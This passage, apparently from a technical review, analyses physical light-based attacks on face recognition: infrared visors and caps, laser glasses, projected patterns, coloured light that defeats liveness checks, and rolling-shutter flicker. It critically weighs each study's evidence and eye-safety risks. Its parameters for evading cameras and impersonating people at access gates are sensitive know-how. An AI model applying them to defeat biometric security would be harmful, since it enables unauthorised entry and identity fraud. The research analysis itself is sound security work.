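
value = k · T · (F + G),

where F is the light that reaches the pixel from the face, G the infrared glare in the same pixel, T the exposure time and k the gain. Suppose automatic exposure keeps the face itself at 100. The glare then adds 100 · G / F. A brighter room raises F and leaves G as it was, so the glare counts for less. If a lamp adds 150 levels in a dim room at 67.5 lux, it adds about 20 in an office at 500 lux and only half a level outdoors at 20,000 lux.

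Most infrared LEDs emit light in a narrow cone, so the bright spot in the image fades when the wearer turns and the camera is no longer inside the cone. Turning also changes where the LEDs appear on the face. An LED that covers the corner of an eye from the front may appear over the temple from the side.

An infrared-cut filter reduces G directly. If it lets through 1% of the lamp's light, the 150 levels in the dim room become 1.5, and the wearer would need a lamp 100 times as strong to make up for it. *Invisible Reflections* (Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2024), a study of attacks on traffic-sign recognition, shows an infrared laser that is visible in the picture from a camera without a filter but not in the picture from a camera with one. Infrared glasses are therefore most likely to work against night-vision cameras and cameras with leaky filters.

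Ultraviolet light may raise different problems from infrared, because infrared-cut filters are not designed to block it, although glass lenses absorb part of it. In *Omni-Angle Assault*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) put ultraviolet emitters on a hat and used a learning program to search for the best combination of distance, power and wavelength.

### The Privacy Visor

In *Privacy Protection Techniques Using Differences in Human and Device Sensitivity*, Echizen (2012) presented the Privacy Visor as protection for people who end up in strangers' photographs. If someone posted such a photograph with its time and location, a face search could reveal who was there. Covering or painting the face would also prevent this, but it makes conversation awkward. The visor grew out of the same group's earlier work, which used infrared light to spoil recordings made in cinemas.

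The goggles have eleven LEDs with a peak wavelength of 870 nm, eight around the eyes and three around the nose. According to the analysis by Yamada and colleagues, a Haar cascade relies on these areas being dark to detect a face. The six LEDs above the eyes follow the curve of the goggles and point in slightly different directions, so that some of their light also reaches cameras off to one side.

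The researchers photographed ten people between 20 and 40 years old without the visor, with it switched off, and with it switched on. They took pictures from straight ahead and from 10 and 20 degrees to the side, at distances from 1 to 20 metres in the published paper and up to 22 metres in Echizen's slides. The camera was an ordinary compact with a CCD sensor. Fluorescent lamps lit the room at 67.5 lux, which is dim, and the camera automatically set a long exposure of a tenth of a second. The researchers then used a Haar cascade from OpenCV to search the pictures for faces.

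With the visor switched on, the cascade found no faces at any distance or angle. When the visor was off or absent, the cascade found all ten faces from the front at every distance below 16 metres, and all ten from 20 degrees to the side below 11 metres. Beyond these distances, it missed more faces as the distance increased, even without infrared light.

The pictures taken with the visor switched off separate the effect of the light from that of the goggles, and the goggles alone did little. In a separate test, Echizen put five kinds of sunglasses on a person, and Google's photo software Picasa recognised the person in every picture. Dark lenses darken the eye region, and a Haar cascade already treats a dark eye region as a sign of a face.

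The long-range results are weaker evidence of the light's effect. The detector's smallest search window was 20 pixels wide. If the camera had a typical wide-angle view of about 65 degrees, a face 15 centimetres wide would cover only about 24 pixels at 16 metres. That is close to the detector's limit, so a small disturbance would have been enough to prevent detection.

In the pictures from 1 metre, the visor did not always remove every sign of a face. The cascade accepted no window on the face from the front, but it still accepted one from 20 degrees to the side. Yamada and colleagues' rule did not count a single isolated candidate as a face. A more lenient rule would have detected this face but produced more false alarms elsewhere.

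The perfect score may not hold for other people, conditions or detectors. Zero detections among ten people are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a detection rate of up to 26% in a larger group. More pictures of the same ten people narrow this range only a little, because pictures of one person resemble each other. The dim room and long exposure made the LEDs more effective, and the CCD sensor may have spread their glare more widely than a modern sensor would. Yamada and colleagues also tested the visor on the same cascade they had used to decide where to place the LEDs.

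The visor is less effective against later detectors. MTCNN and RetinaFace both found the faces when Wang and colleagues ran them on the attack pictures from the Privacy Visor paper. The test used only a few pictures copied from the publication, and a brighter lamp might still have defeated the newer detectors. But the result fits the way the visor works. Reversing the contrast around the eyes removes the evidence a Haar cascade needs in its first stages, while a neural network can still use the mouth, the jaw and the outline of the head.

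### The visor without a power supply

The lamps needed a battery, and by the end of 2012 Echizen was planning a version without one. It would cover the normally dark parts of the face with material that reflects light towards the camera, and the normally bright parts with material that absorbs it. Unlike a lamp, an absorbing material can darken the bright area of the nose.

The version that Echizen's institute later demonstrated relied mainly on reflection. CIO's *How Japan's Privacy Visor fools face-recognition cameras* describes it as a semitransparent plastic sheet with a white pattern, wrapped around a 3D-printed frame. The sheet was angled to reflect ceiling light into the camera, which made the eye region unusually bright. In the demonstration, a recognition program identified a person wearing sunglasses but not the same person wearing the visor. The institute planned to sell a version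 with a titanium frame from June 2016 for at least 30,000 yen.

Without the lamps, the design relies on reflected visible light, which an infrared-cut filter does not stop. In the formula above, G now rises together with F, so a brighter ceiling lamp no longer weakens the effect. However, the wearer now depends on light from above. A window behind the camera or a lamp at face height would light the sheet from another direction and might not produce the same bright band.

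A white surface is also less powerful than a lamp. It can reflect at most about as much light as falls on it, so unless it acts like a mirror, it will be only a few times brighter than skin. That is enough to reverse the contrast between eyes and cheeks, but seldom enough to clip a large part of the face. People can also see the sheet, and it blocks about half the light to the wearer's eyes. *CIO* describes only a demonstration and gives no detection rates, so its evidence for the unpowered visor is weaker than that for the version with lamps.

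Biometric Update's *AVG develops glasses that obscure face to facial recognition software* describes a prototype that the security company AVG showed at a trade fair in 2015. The glasses combined infrared LEDs around the eyes and nose with a coating that reflected a camera's flash back towards the camera. Such a coating needs no lamp of its own, but it overexposes the picture only when the photographer uses a flash close to the lens.

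### Agile: a laser in a pair of glasses

Agile is meant for a person standing 20 to 60 centimetres from a camera that checks identities. A small laser in the person's glasses points directly at the lens. Wang and colleagues vary the strength of the light to try to cause detection failure, dodging or impersonation.

A laser produces a different pattern from an LED because its light has almost a single wavelength. Light that takes slightly different paths through the camera lens meets again at the sensor, where the waves reinforce each other in some places and cancel out in others. For two overlapping beams with intensities I₁ and I₂, the textbook formula is

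I = I₁ + I₂ + 2 · √(I₁ · I₂) · cos(2πΔ / λ),

where Δ is the difference between the two path lengths and λ the wavelength. In a round lens, Δ changes with the distance from the centre of the pattern, so the result is a set of bright and dark rings.

The waves stay in step only over a path difference of roughly λ² / δ, where δ is the spread of wavelengths in the light. This distance is about 0.02 mm for an 870 nm LED with a spread of 40 nm, much less than the thickness of a lens, and about 6 mm for a 785 nm laser with a spread of 0.1 nm. An LED therefore leaves a smooth blob in the picture, while a laser leaves rings. In the pictures from Agile, the bright dot at the centre clips, and the light around it blurs the face and raises the red channel values.

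Wang and colleagues use this optical model to predict the attack before anyone puts on the glasses. They calculate the ring pattern for a given laser strength and distance, add it to photographs of the attacker, and run the recognition model on the altered photographs. They keep the settings that achieve the intended result. For impersonation, they also compare which parts of each face matter most to the model, to choose the attacker with the best chance of passing for a given victim.

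Tests without this preparation show why it is needed. The researchers tried 190 laser strengths in turn, and the outcome depended strongly on the aim.

**Detection failure** needs the least precision, because the attacker only has to exceed a certain laser strength. As the laser gets stronger, the blur spreads across the face until the overexposure is so severe that the software finds no face. Whether this helps the attacker depends on the system. Wang and colleagues point out that some gates open only when the software has detected a face that is not on a list of banned people, so a banned visitor whose face goes undetected stays outside.

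**Dodging** requires the software to detect the face and then fail to recognise it. Five people tried this against the recognition model FaceNet with the 785 nm laser. On average, 18 of the 190 settings worked, or 9.4%. With weaker light, the software still recognised the person, and with stronger light, it failed to detect a face. The useful range also differed from person to person. People can't safely find a working setting by trial and error in front of the camera, because a match in a single frame is enough to identify them.

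In **impersonation** tests with MTCNN as the detector and DeepFace as the recognition model, all 15 participants passed as at least one of 1,000 people in a database. However, large databases produce chance matches even without a laser. If a system wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 1,000, a person has a 63% chance of matching at least one of 1,000 entries. Judging how much the laser contributed therefore requires knowing how many people the participants matched in ordinary light.

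The measure of distance between embeddings also made a large difference. In simulations with the same 15 laser settings, the participants together matched 722 people in the database under one measure, 370 under another and 181 under a third.

Passing as a chosen victim was much harder. Each of the 15 participants tried 190 settings against each of five victims, for a total of 2,850 attempts per victim. They succeeded 22, 17 and 6 times against three of the victims and never against the other two, so the highest success rate was 0.77%. The paper prints the rate for six successes as 2.1%, but 6 out of 2,850 is 0.21%. Going through all the settings took an average of 283.5 seconds.

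The simulation is meant to replace this search with a few promising settings. Wang and colleagues give the example of an 80% success rate within 8 seconds. Comparing this with 0.77% is not quite fair, because the simulation also discards pairs of attackers and victims that are unlikely to work. The full method assumes that the attacker knows the recognition model, the camera's properties and the faces in the database. Wang and colleagues report that Agile remained effective against commercial models with less of this knowledge, but the attacker then has less information for choosing the settings.

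Time also helps an impersonator, because a door camera usually keeps taking pictures until it recognises someone. The impersonator may fail for several seconds and still get in.

### Agile and infrared-cut filters

Wang and colleagues justify using infrared light by noting that a bare CMOS sensor is sensitive to it, but most colour cameras have an infrared-cut filter in front of the sensor. A good filter blocks nearly all light at 785 nm, so even with a laser, too little may reach the sensor for the attack to work.

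The paper also considers a 685 nm laser, which is close to the wavelength where many of these filters begin to block light. More of its light would get through than from a 785 nm laser, but 685 nm is deep red and falls within the visible range by the paper's own limit of 700 nm. An attacker therefore has to choose between a laser that is harder to see and one that is more likely to pass the filter. The eye is not very sensitive to either wavelength, but someone who looks directly at a bright enough 785 nm laser may still notice a faint red point.

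### Wide glare and narrow beams

The choice between LEDs and a laser depends mostly on where the camera is. The table compares the three devices.

| | Privacy Visor with LEDs | Unpowered visor | Agile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Infrared, 870 nm | Reflected visible light | Laser, 685 or 785 nm |
| Range | 1 to 20 metres in tests | Short-range demonstration | 20 to 60 centimetres |
| Aim | Roughly towards the camera | Depends on light from above | Directly at the lens |
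| Infrared-cut filter | Weakens it | Has little effect | Weakens it, especially at 785 nm |
| Main effect on the face | Brightens the eyes and nose | Brightens the eyes | Rings, blur and overexposure |

A laser puts far more of its light into the lens than an LED of the same power, if the beam hits the lens. When the wearer's head turns by one degree, the beam moves 7 millimetres at a distance of 40 centimetres and 87 millimetres at 5 metres. Camera lenses are often only a few millimetres wide. Someone standing still in front of a door camera may be able to keep the beam on the lens, but someone walking past a surveillance camera will not do so for long. An LED's wide cone needs less precise aim and can reach several cameras at once, including ones the wearer has not noticed.

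The LED's weaker glare may not defeat newer detectors. A detector such as MTCNN or RetinaFace probably fails only when the light covers or saturates much more of the face than the Privacy Visor did. A laser at close range can do that without a precise pattern.

Precision matters more for the other two aims. *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026) notes that lens distortion, sensor noise, colour correction and image compression can all alter a physical disturbance before it reaches the recognition model. Attacks that ignore these steps lose much of their effect in real pictures. Faint rings meant to move an embedding towards a particular victim are easier to disrupt than a large white patch.

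### Eye safety

Yamada and colleagues give no exposure limit for the Privacy Visor. They write that the infrared signals do not affect the wearer's vision, but this only means that people do not see them. The eye focuses near-infrared light onto the retina much as it does visible light. Invisibility makes a strong source more dangerous, because people have no reason to blink or turn away from light that does not look bright.

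Wang and colleagues call their design safe. They chose low-power lasers partly for this reason, and their university's laser safety committee approved the experiments for a controlled laboratory, but not for use in public. They also criticise Zhou and colleagues' cap for exposing the wearer's eyes to three strong infrared LEDs from about 3 inches (8 centimetres) away. Agile's beam points away from the wearer, but it could enter the eyes of anyone standing next to the camera and looking at the glasses.

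## Infrared and visible light cast on the face

A lamp that lights the wearer's own face does not have to be aimed at the camera's lens, because every camera that sees the face also records the light on it. However, so little of this light reaches the lens that the lamp must be much stronger, or the room darker, than when the lamp points at the camera. The attacker can choose where the light falls and how bright it is, and can therefore alter the face that the software measures as well as hide it.

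Zhou and colleagues put small infrared LEDs under the peak of a cap. They flooded the face with infrared to prevent detection, and calculated the position and strength of a few spots of light to impersonate a chosen victim. Later studies used visible light from a laser pointer, projectors and coloured lamps.

### The model of an infrared spot

If a program may change every pixel of a photograph, it will usually find a pattern that no lamp can produce. Zhou and colleagues therefore let their program change only what an LED can change. They treat each spot as a round glow that fades from its centre like the bell curve of a normal distribution. In simplified form, the brightness at a distance d from the centre is

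b = s · exp(−d² / 2σ²),

where s is the brightness at the centre and σ sets the width. Four numbers describe a spot: the horizontal and vertical position of its centre, σ and s. The colour is fixed: the program always uses the ratio of red, green and blue that the researchers had measured on one person's face.

Suppose a spot has a σ of 10 pixels and adds 60 levels of blue at its centre. By the fixed ratio, it also adds 34 levels of red and 21 of green there. The added blue falls to 36 levels at 10 pixels from the centre and to 8 at 20 pixels.

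The program adds up five such spots, multiplies the sum by a strength factor, and adds the result to a photograph of the attacker. This gives 21 adjustable numbers, four for each spot and one for the overall strength. FaceNet computes an embedding of the altered photograph, and the program adjusts the numbers over 200 steps to reduce the distance to the victim's embedding. This search took about 100 seconds. If the distance was then below the matching threshold of 1.242, the program ran another 200 steps to reduce it further.

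The search requires a copy of the recognition model. Zhou and colleagues consider this realistic because many developers use a published network without retraining it. They also suggest, but did not test, a version that works without the copy by changing each number slightly and querying the system to see how the distance changes. This would take at least 21 extra queries per step, and few door cameras output the distance.

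The model simplifies how light behaves on a face. It adds the same brightness to an eyebrow as to the skin beside it, whereas a real lamp brightens each surface in proportion to how much light that surface reflects. It also draws each spot as a circle, although the curve of a nose or cheek would distort it. Zhou and colleagues argue that the attack tolerates such errors because it has so few adjustable numbers. But five round spots cannot change an embedding nearly as much as a pattern of thousands of independent pixels can.

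### The five-second detection test

To test whether the cap could prevent detection, one experimenter wore it in front of a camera and turned his head as far as he could during a five-second clip. The researchers ran every frame through AlignDlib, which uses dlib to find and align faces, and it found no face in any of them.

This supports the limited conclusion that infrared cast on the skin can defeat dlib's detector without a lamp pointing at the lens. In this case, the effect held while the head moved.

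The result is weak evidence that the method works on other people. At the 95% confidence level, one success with one wearer is compatible with a method that works on only 5% of wearers. The number of frames does not change this, because they all show the same face. Skin, glasses, hair and the fit of the cap could affect the outcome.

Head rotation also complicates the result. Bakker and colleagues found that dlib's HOG detector misses many turned faces in ordinary light, so it would probably have missed some of these frames with the lamps off. Rotation alone is unlikely to explain a clip without a single detection, unless the wearer never faced the camera, but Zhou and colleagues report no matching clip without infrared to show how much the light contributed.

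The test used only one camera and one detection tool, so its results may not apply to others. A better infrared-cut filter would have weakened the light, and a neural-network detector such as MTCNN might have found the face anyway. Zhou and colleagues also write that a wearer would need more or stronger lamps outdoors, so they do not claim that the cap would work in daylight.

### Whether the light fooled the software or the sensor

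Zhou and colleagues claim that the Privacy Visor disturbs the sensor, whereas their own cap fools the alignment model. The light does take a different path in each device, but this does not show which component fails.

AlignDlib's empty result most likely came from the face detector, so "alignment model" is probably the wrong name for the software that failed. The test is not evidence of misplaced landmarks, because the program probably never tried to place any.

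The sensor may also have contributed. If the infrared caused clipping over large areas of the face, the detail was lost before any software ran. Otherwise, the detector received an intact picture with misleading edges and contrasts. Counting the clipped pixels in the footage would show which happened, but Zhou and colleagues do not report a count.

Their estimate of the lamps' strength makes clipping plausible. They calculated up to about 2,100 watts of infrared per square metre of skin, while office lighting of 500 lux delivers about 2 watts of visible light per square metre. Even if a filter blocked 99% of the infrared, the remainder would be about ten times as strong as the room light. Silicon's weaker response to infrared and the camera's automatic exposure would reduce this difference, but the brightest parts of the spots could still clip.

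The claim about fooling software better fits the impersonation attack, in which the system finds and aligns the face but the spots change the embedding it computes.

### Impersonation and the initial distance

To estimate how often the program can find a suitable arrangement of spots, Zhou and colleagues photographed three volunteers as attackers and used the photographs in LFW as victims. They grouped the victims by their distance from each attacker in ordinary light, leaving out those closer than the threshold of 1.242, whom the attacker could already impersonate without infrared, and those further away than 1.7. The table shows how often the calculated spots brought the distance below the threshold. The second column gives the reduction needed, calculated by subtracting 1.242 from the limits of each group.

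| Initial distance | Reduction needed | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 | Attacker 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.242 to 1.4 | Up to 0.158 | 74.73% | 75.97% | 73.09% |
| 1.4 to 1.55 | 0.158 to 0.308 | 48.07% | 46.82% | 46.76% |
| 1.55 to 1.7 | 0.308 to 0.458 | 14.17% | 19.03% | 19.45% |

The spots reduced the distance by an average of 0.23 for all three attackers. That is more than was needed for any victim in the nearest group and less than was needed for any in the furthest group. It is near the middle of the range needed for the second group, where about half the searches succeeded.

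The paper's abstract gives a success rate of over 70%, which applies only to the nearest group. The conclusion more carefully limits the figure to victims who have "some similarity" to the attacker. The rate for a randomly chosen victim would be below 70% if many people were in the two further groups, but the table does not give the size of each group. Zhou and colleagues point out that a team of attackers could improve its chances by sending whichever member looks most like the victim.

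All these percentages come from tests in which the program drew the spots onto existing photographs and passed the edited images to FaceNet, without using a lamp to project the spots or a camera to record them. As formulated in the paper, the search also does not detect or align the face again after adding the spots. Croft and colleagues' experiments with digital noise showed that even a small shift of the crop can weaken an attack calculated for an exact position.

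In the physical test, one experimenter tried to impersonate four people from LFW, whom the researchers had picked at random from those at a distance between 1.242 and 1.4. He had up to ten minutes per victim to adjust the lamps and could watch the distance change as he did so. He got below the threshold for all four. Setting the lamps by eye was rarely enough, and in one case the distance was still too large after he had used software to match the calculated spots. Further adjustment by trial and error solved this, and sometimes gave a smaller distance than the computer had predicted.

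Four successes out of four show that real lamps can produce such an impersonation, but they do not confirm the rate of about 75% or show whether the attack works for victims who look less like the attacker. The experimenter also had continuous feedback from a copy of the model, which an attacker at a locked door would not have.

In their survey of physical attacks, Wang and colleagues conclude that infrared works better for dodging than for impersonation, because a few separate spots cannot imitate the continuous shape of another face. The low success rates for distant victims support this, but the four physical cases show that it isn't a strict rule. An impersonator only has to move the embedding across a threshold and doesn't need to look like the victim to a person.

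### Infrared on the skin

Zhou and colleagues estimated the irradiance, the power reaching each square metre of skin, by dividing an LED's light output by the area of its spot. They got about 2,100 watts per square metre, 50% more than the 1,413 they give for sunlight. However, their sunlight figure applies above the atmosphere. Strong sun at ground level delivers roughly 1,000, about half their estimate for the LED.

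The researchers warn of something like sunburn, but sunburn comes from ultraviolet light, and near-infrared light mainly heats tissue. They say it is unclear whether long exposure would harm the eyes or skin. Because of the possible risk, they did not recruit a large group of volunteers, and their experimenter rested for five minutes after every minute of exposure. They chose this limit themselves and cite no official one.

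The limit affects how useful the attack is, as well as how safe. Someone who followed it could use the lamps for only one minute in six, which may be enough at a door but not for a walk through a city with many cameras.

### From infrared to a visible laser spot

Frearson and Nguyen (2020), in *Adversarial Attack on Facial Recognition using Visible Light*, also began with an infrared cap, but its effects were inconsistent. In the first photograph with the lamps on, a face detector's confidence fell by about 25%, while the recognition system's confidence in the correct identity rose by about 15%. After the researchers used a program to choose better positions for the infrared spots, the detector's confidence in the frontal photograph was 99.64%, compared with 99.93% without infrared.

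They gave up infrared for practical reasons. Their laptop's built-in camera had an infrared-cut filter, so the spots were faint unless the room was dim, and it was hard to reproduce the same dim light for every test. The lamps mostly lit the forehead, and little light reached below the nose even in complete darkness. The spots also changed shape on the curves of the face, so the program's model did not match them well.

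Frearson and Nguyen used a green laser pointer to cast a small, round spot on any part of the face, in any room. People can see the spot, so the attack lost its main advantage. A laser near the face is also dangerous, and the researchers discarded tests in which the program placed the spot on or near the eyes.

Their program slid a picture of the spot across a photograph in steps of 20 pixels and kept the position where the face detector was least confident. They assumed this position would also disturb a separate recognition system based on FaceNet. They then photographed one person, the first author, with the real laser in place and reported ten tests each from the front, left and right.

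Detection did not fail, and the detector's confidence with the laser on never dropped below 68%. The recognition system became less confident in eight of the ten frontal tests, in seven tests from the left and in six from the right. Frearson and Nguyen count any drop in confidence as a success, whether or not the system still recognised the person, so these are not attack success rates in the usual sense.

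The effect may also be smaller than it looks. The recognition system's confidence fell by an average of 28.53% in the successful tests, but this average excludes the tests in which confidence rose. Across all 30 tests, the average fall, calculated from the values in the paper, was about 7 percentage points. Even without a laser, a slight head movement lowered the frontal confidence by almost 20%. The researchers sensibly selected the ten tests with the least head movement from a pool of 60, but this did not eliminate movement.

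Frearson and Nguyen also found that when the detector became less confident, the recognition system often became more confident, and vice versa. They conclude that, contrary to the assumption behind the program, a spot chosen to disturb detection does not reliably disturb recognition. Recognition depends on the details that distinguish one face from others, which the detector does not need in order to find a face.

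### Projected patterns

A projector can cast a detailed image, which can change an embedding in many more ways than a few spots of light can. In *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, Nguyen, Arora and colleagues (2020) calculated a pattern from photographs of the attacker and the target and projected it onto the attacker's face.

The pattern has to work while the head moves. The usual way to achieve this is to test each version of the pattern on many shifted, rotated and resized copies of the face, which takes a long time. Nguyen and colleagues instead combine the copies into one average image,

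x(avg) = w₀ · x + w₁ · T₁(x) + w₂ · T₂(x) + …,

where x is the photograph, each T moves, turns or resizes it, and the weights w add up to 1. The recognition model then has to process only one average image instead of every copy. This is an approximation, because the embedding of an average face is not the average of the separate embeddings. The program therefore optimises the pattern for the original photograph at the same time.

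The tests involved 50 people in a room with fixed lighting. For each attempt, the camera recorded the face for about 30 seconds while the person moved naturally. The researchers had full access to two recognition models, FaceNet and SphereFace. To attack a commercial system whose workings they did not know, they used patterns calculated with FaceNet.

| Aim | FaceNet | SphereFace | Commercial system |
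|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonate one fixed celebrity | 23 of 25 | 21 of 25 | 15 of 25 |
| Impersonate one of three celebrities | 14 of 15 | 12 of 15 | Not tested |
| Impersonate the five most similar people in LFW | 44 of 50 | 39 of 50 | Not tested |
| Avoid being recognised | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

These attacks cause failures of recognition, not detection. The projector seems to depend less than the infrared cap on finding a victim who resembles the attacker. Its success rate against FaceNet was 88% for the most similar people and 92% for the fixed celebrity. However, the groups were small, and different people took part in the tests.

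An impersonation attempt counted as successful if even one image in the 30 seconds matched the target. This criterion suits a door camera that checks a face repeatedly, but it doesn't show how many images failed to match. It also makes a chance match more likely. The researchers set the threshold so that the system would wrongly accept one comparison in 10,000. If the camera took 900 images and they were independent, the chance of at least one false match would be 8.6%. Successive images are similar, so the real chance is probably lower, and false matches at that rate could not explain a success rate of 60% or more.

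The opposite rule would apply to someone avoiding surveillance, who has to go unrecognised in every image. Nguyen and colleagues do not say whether they applied this rule to the last row of the table. If they counted a single unrecognised image as a success, the perfect scores are much less impressive.

### Pose and room light

A projected pattern does not follow the face when the head moves. If a person's pupils are 6 centimetres apart and 60 pixels apart in the picture, moving the head 1 centimetre sideways shifts the pattern by 10 pixels relative to the face. If the tip of the nose is 10 centimetres from the axis of rotation, turning the head by 10 degrees moves it about 1.7 centimetres, or 17 pixels. Light intended for the nose may then fall on a cheek. Lamps on a cap avoid this problem because they move with the head.

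Turning the head also changes the brightness and shape of the projected pattern. Light that hits the skin at an angle spreads over a larger area and becomes dimmer, and the nose casts a shadow. Averaging over shifted and rotated copies of a flat photograph prepares the pattern for those movements within the image, but it does not reproduce the changes on a three-dimensional face.

Room light weakens a projected pattern, just as it weakens the glare from a lamp, because the camera adjusts to the brighter room. A projector that makes part of a cheek twice as bright as the surrounding skin in a dim room makes it only 20% brighter when the room light is five times as strong.

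A projector also cannot darken skin. If a calculated pattern needs some pixels to be darker, the projector can only imitate this by brightening everything around them. This takes more light, so the pattern is harder to produce in a bright room.

Nguyen and colleagues report that strong room light, extreme head positions and poor focus caused failures. They do not give the number of failures for each cause, so their tests show that these conditions can cause failure but not how severe each must be to do so.

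VLA, a projection attack from 2019, is also meant to hide the pattern from people. According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, the projector alternates images so quickly that people nearby hardly notice the pattern. If one image adds some light to a base level and the next subtracts the same amount, the eye sees only the base level. A camera can still record the pattern if its exposure falls mostly within one image, but the pattern cancels out if the exposure covers both equally.

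VLA uses patches of similar colour instead of changing each pixel separately, which makes it less sensitive to movement. A patch 30 pixels wide still overlaps most of its intended area after a shift of 5 pixels, while a pattern of single pixels no longer lines up. VLA aims to disrupt recognition, so the system still has to find the face first. Wang and colleagues' description of VLA doesn't include a success rate. They rate illumination attacks in general as low to medium in robustness and low in transferability, meaning a pattern made for one recognition model often fails on another.

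ProjAttacker, published by Wei and colleagues in 2025, deals with the physical problems more directly, though it is also an attack on recognition rather than detection. It fits the pattern to a three-dimensional model of the face and calculates how projected light, skin and room light combine. A neural network imitates the camera's image processing, so the program can allow for colour correction and similar changes when it calculates the pattern. Wei and colleagues think that modelling the camera recovers much of the success that earlier patterns lost in real photographs, but they give no figure. Even a perfect model cannot help when the room light is much stronger than the projector, or when the head moves in a way the program did not allow for.

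### Coloured light on a printed portrait

*Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) presents AdvColor, an attack in which the attacker holds up a printed photograph of the victim and lights it with a single colour. The photograph already has the right identity, so the attacker doesn't need to make one person's face pass for another's. The colour makes the print pass the liveness check, which tests whether the camera sees a live person and not a print, screen or mask.

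The computer simulation turns the photograph grey and multiplies the grey value by three factors between 0 and 1, one each for red, green and blue. Because the search has only three numbers to choose, it does not need access to the workings of the liveness check. It tries colours and uses only the check's "live" or "fake" results and a score for the quality of the face image. The program also varies the brightness, blur and position of the picture to find colours that would still work in real conditions.

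In the physical tests, the researchers photographed the prints with a phone and ran the pictures through the software on a computer. The liveness check accepted only 7% of the prints in ordinary light, but 96% in the best arrangement of camera and coloured light. The reported success rate for the whole system in that arrangement was 88%. If the paper's definition is taken literally, the 88% counts only pictures that had already passed the liveness and quality checks, so at most about 84% of all the pictures passed every stage.

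The attack was much weaker against two commercial liveness checks, which accepted 10.6% and 3.2% of 500 pictures. Cao and colleagues could not search for the best colour for these systems, so they used random colours, angles and distances. One product also required the area around the face to be visible, which exposed the edges of the paper, and the other often rejected pictures because of the lighting. Without the acceptance rates for the same prints in ordinary light, it is unclear how many of these successes were due to the colour.

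A uniform colour has practical advantages over a projected pattern. It does not have to line up with the eyes or mouth, and a flat print has no raised features to cast shadows. Its success still depends on the viewpoint. When Cao and colleagues reused one colour for many prints, the liveness check accepted 95% when the camera faced the print directly, but 60% when the camera was 30 degrees to one side, although the direction of the light also differed between these tests.

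Anyone nearby can see both the print and the coloured light. Cao and colleagues argue that this matters little at an unattended door. They asked 40 people working in industry to compare types of attack, and most considered visible, easily applied changes more harmful than faint digital noise. The survey did not measure how often such attacks happen or succeed.

### Stopping detection or changing identity

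Strong light helps an attacker who wants the detector to miss the face, but it can ruin an impersonation. For one image, the chance of passing as the victim is

P(success) = P(face found) · P(match | face found),

where the second factor is the chance of a match once the system has found a face. More light usually lowers the first factor. It may raise the second for a while, because a larger change can move the embedding closer to the victim's.

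In a hypothetical example, a weak pattern leaves the face detectable in 99% of images and produces a match in 10% of those, so the attack succeeds in about 10% of images. A stronger pattern leaves the face detectable in 90% and produces a match in 60% of those, which raises the success rate to 54%. If the attacker then increases the brightness until the detector finds only 20% of the faces, the success rate drops to 16%, even if 80% of those faces match. Nguyen and colleagues observed the same effect. When the projected light covered most of the face, detection failed, and so did the attack. Light on only part of the face, such as the cheeks or forehead, worked more often.

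A detection error does not always stop the attack. In one of the successful impersonations, the rectangle in the picture suggests that the detector had failed, yet the commercial system accepted the attacker as the target. That system may have used a different detector, or it may have computed the embedding from a badly placed box, but it needed some crop to make a comparison.

Cao and colleagues measured a similar conflict in their simulations. When their program targeted only the liveness check, it succeeded with all 50 test pictures, but the success rate for the whole system was 29%. When the program also had to preserve the quality of the face image, it still fooled the liveness check every time, and the whole-system rate rose to 94%. A competing method that added large digital disturbances also passed the liveness check with every picture, but its overall success rate was 29%, partly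 because the faces had become hard to detect.

Dodging allows more room for error than impersonation if the attacker only wants to escape a surveillance search. Light that is too strong for impersonation can still work, because the attacker's name stays out of the results whether the system misses the face or fails to recognise it. The same light would not get the attacker through a door that opens only for a recognised user.

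## Room lighting that flickers too fast to see

An ordinary lamp that switches on and off very quickly can put dark stripes across a face in a photograph while everyone in the room sees steady light. The camera must have a rolling shutter, which exposes the rows of the image one after another. Unlike the infrared cap and the projectors, this attack needs nothing on the person's head and no pattern calculated for one face, but the attacker must control the lamp.

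### How flicker becomes bands

The eye blends flashes that follow each other fast enough. Fang and colleagues, citing earlier eye research, put the limit at about 200 flashes a second. The lamp in their tests flashed 500 to 1,667 times a second. They don't report testing whether people could see the flicker, and people can sometimes notice flicker above that limit as a trail of separate images when they move their eyes.

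A rolling-shutter camera doesn't blend the flashes in the same way, because each row collects light during a slightly different period. Row i starts at the time

t(i) = t(0) + i · t_d,

where t_d is the row delay, the time between the start of one row and the start of the next. The row then collects light for the exposure time t_e, so the integral of the lamp's brightness in the earlier formula for pixel values runs from t(i) to t(i) + t_e. If this integral is close to zero, the whole row is dark, whatever part of the face it shows.

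*Invisible Perturbations* (Sayles, Hooda and colleagues, 2020) gives a row delay of about 10 microseconds (µs, millionths of a second) for a Samsung Galaxy S7. Suppose that a camera has this delay, that each row collects light for 250 µs, and that a lamp is on for 500 µs and off for 500 µs.

| Row | Exposure, in µs after the lamp comes on | Time with the lamp on | Brightness compared with a steady lamp |
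|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 250 | 250 µs | 100% |
| 25 | 250 to 500 | 250 µs | 100% |
| 40 | 400 to 650 | 100 µs | 40% |
| 50 | 500 to 750 | 0 µs | 0% |
| 75 | 750 to 1,000 | 0 µs | 0% |
| 90 | 900 to 1,150 | 150 µs | 60% |
| 100 | 1,000 to 1,250 | 250 µs | 100% |

The pattern repeats every 100 rows. A quarter of the rows are black, a quarter are fully lit, and the rest fade from one to the other. The bands always run along the sensor's rows. They are vertical in Fang and colleagues' pictures because the sensor's rows run up and down when the phone is upright.

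### Band width and spacing

For the width b of a band and the gap s before the next one, both counted in rows, Fang and colleagues give

b = T · D / t_d and s = T · (1 − D) / t_d.

T is the pulse period, the time from the start of one flash to the start of the next, and D is the duty cycle, the share of that period when the lamp is on. In the example, T is 1,000 µs and D is 0.5, so b and s are both 50 rows. Fang and colleagues kept D at 0.5 throughout, which makes the bright and dark bands equally wide in these formulas.

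The same lamp produces bands of different widths on different cameras. Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues (2021), in *They See Me Rollin'*, estimated a row delay of 18.5 µs for an Axis surveillance camera. On that camera, the example lamp's bands would be 27 rows wide instead of 50. Fang and colleagues don't give the row delay of the phone they used, so their pulse periods can't be converted into rows.

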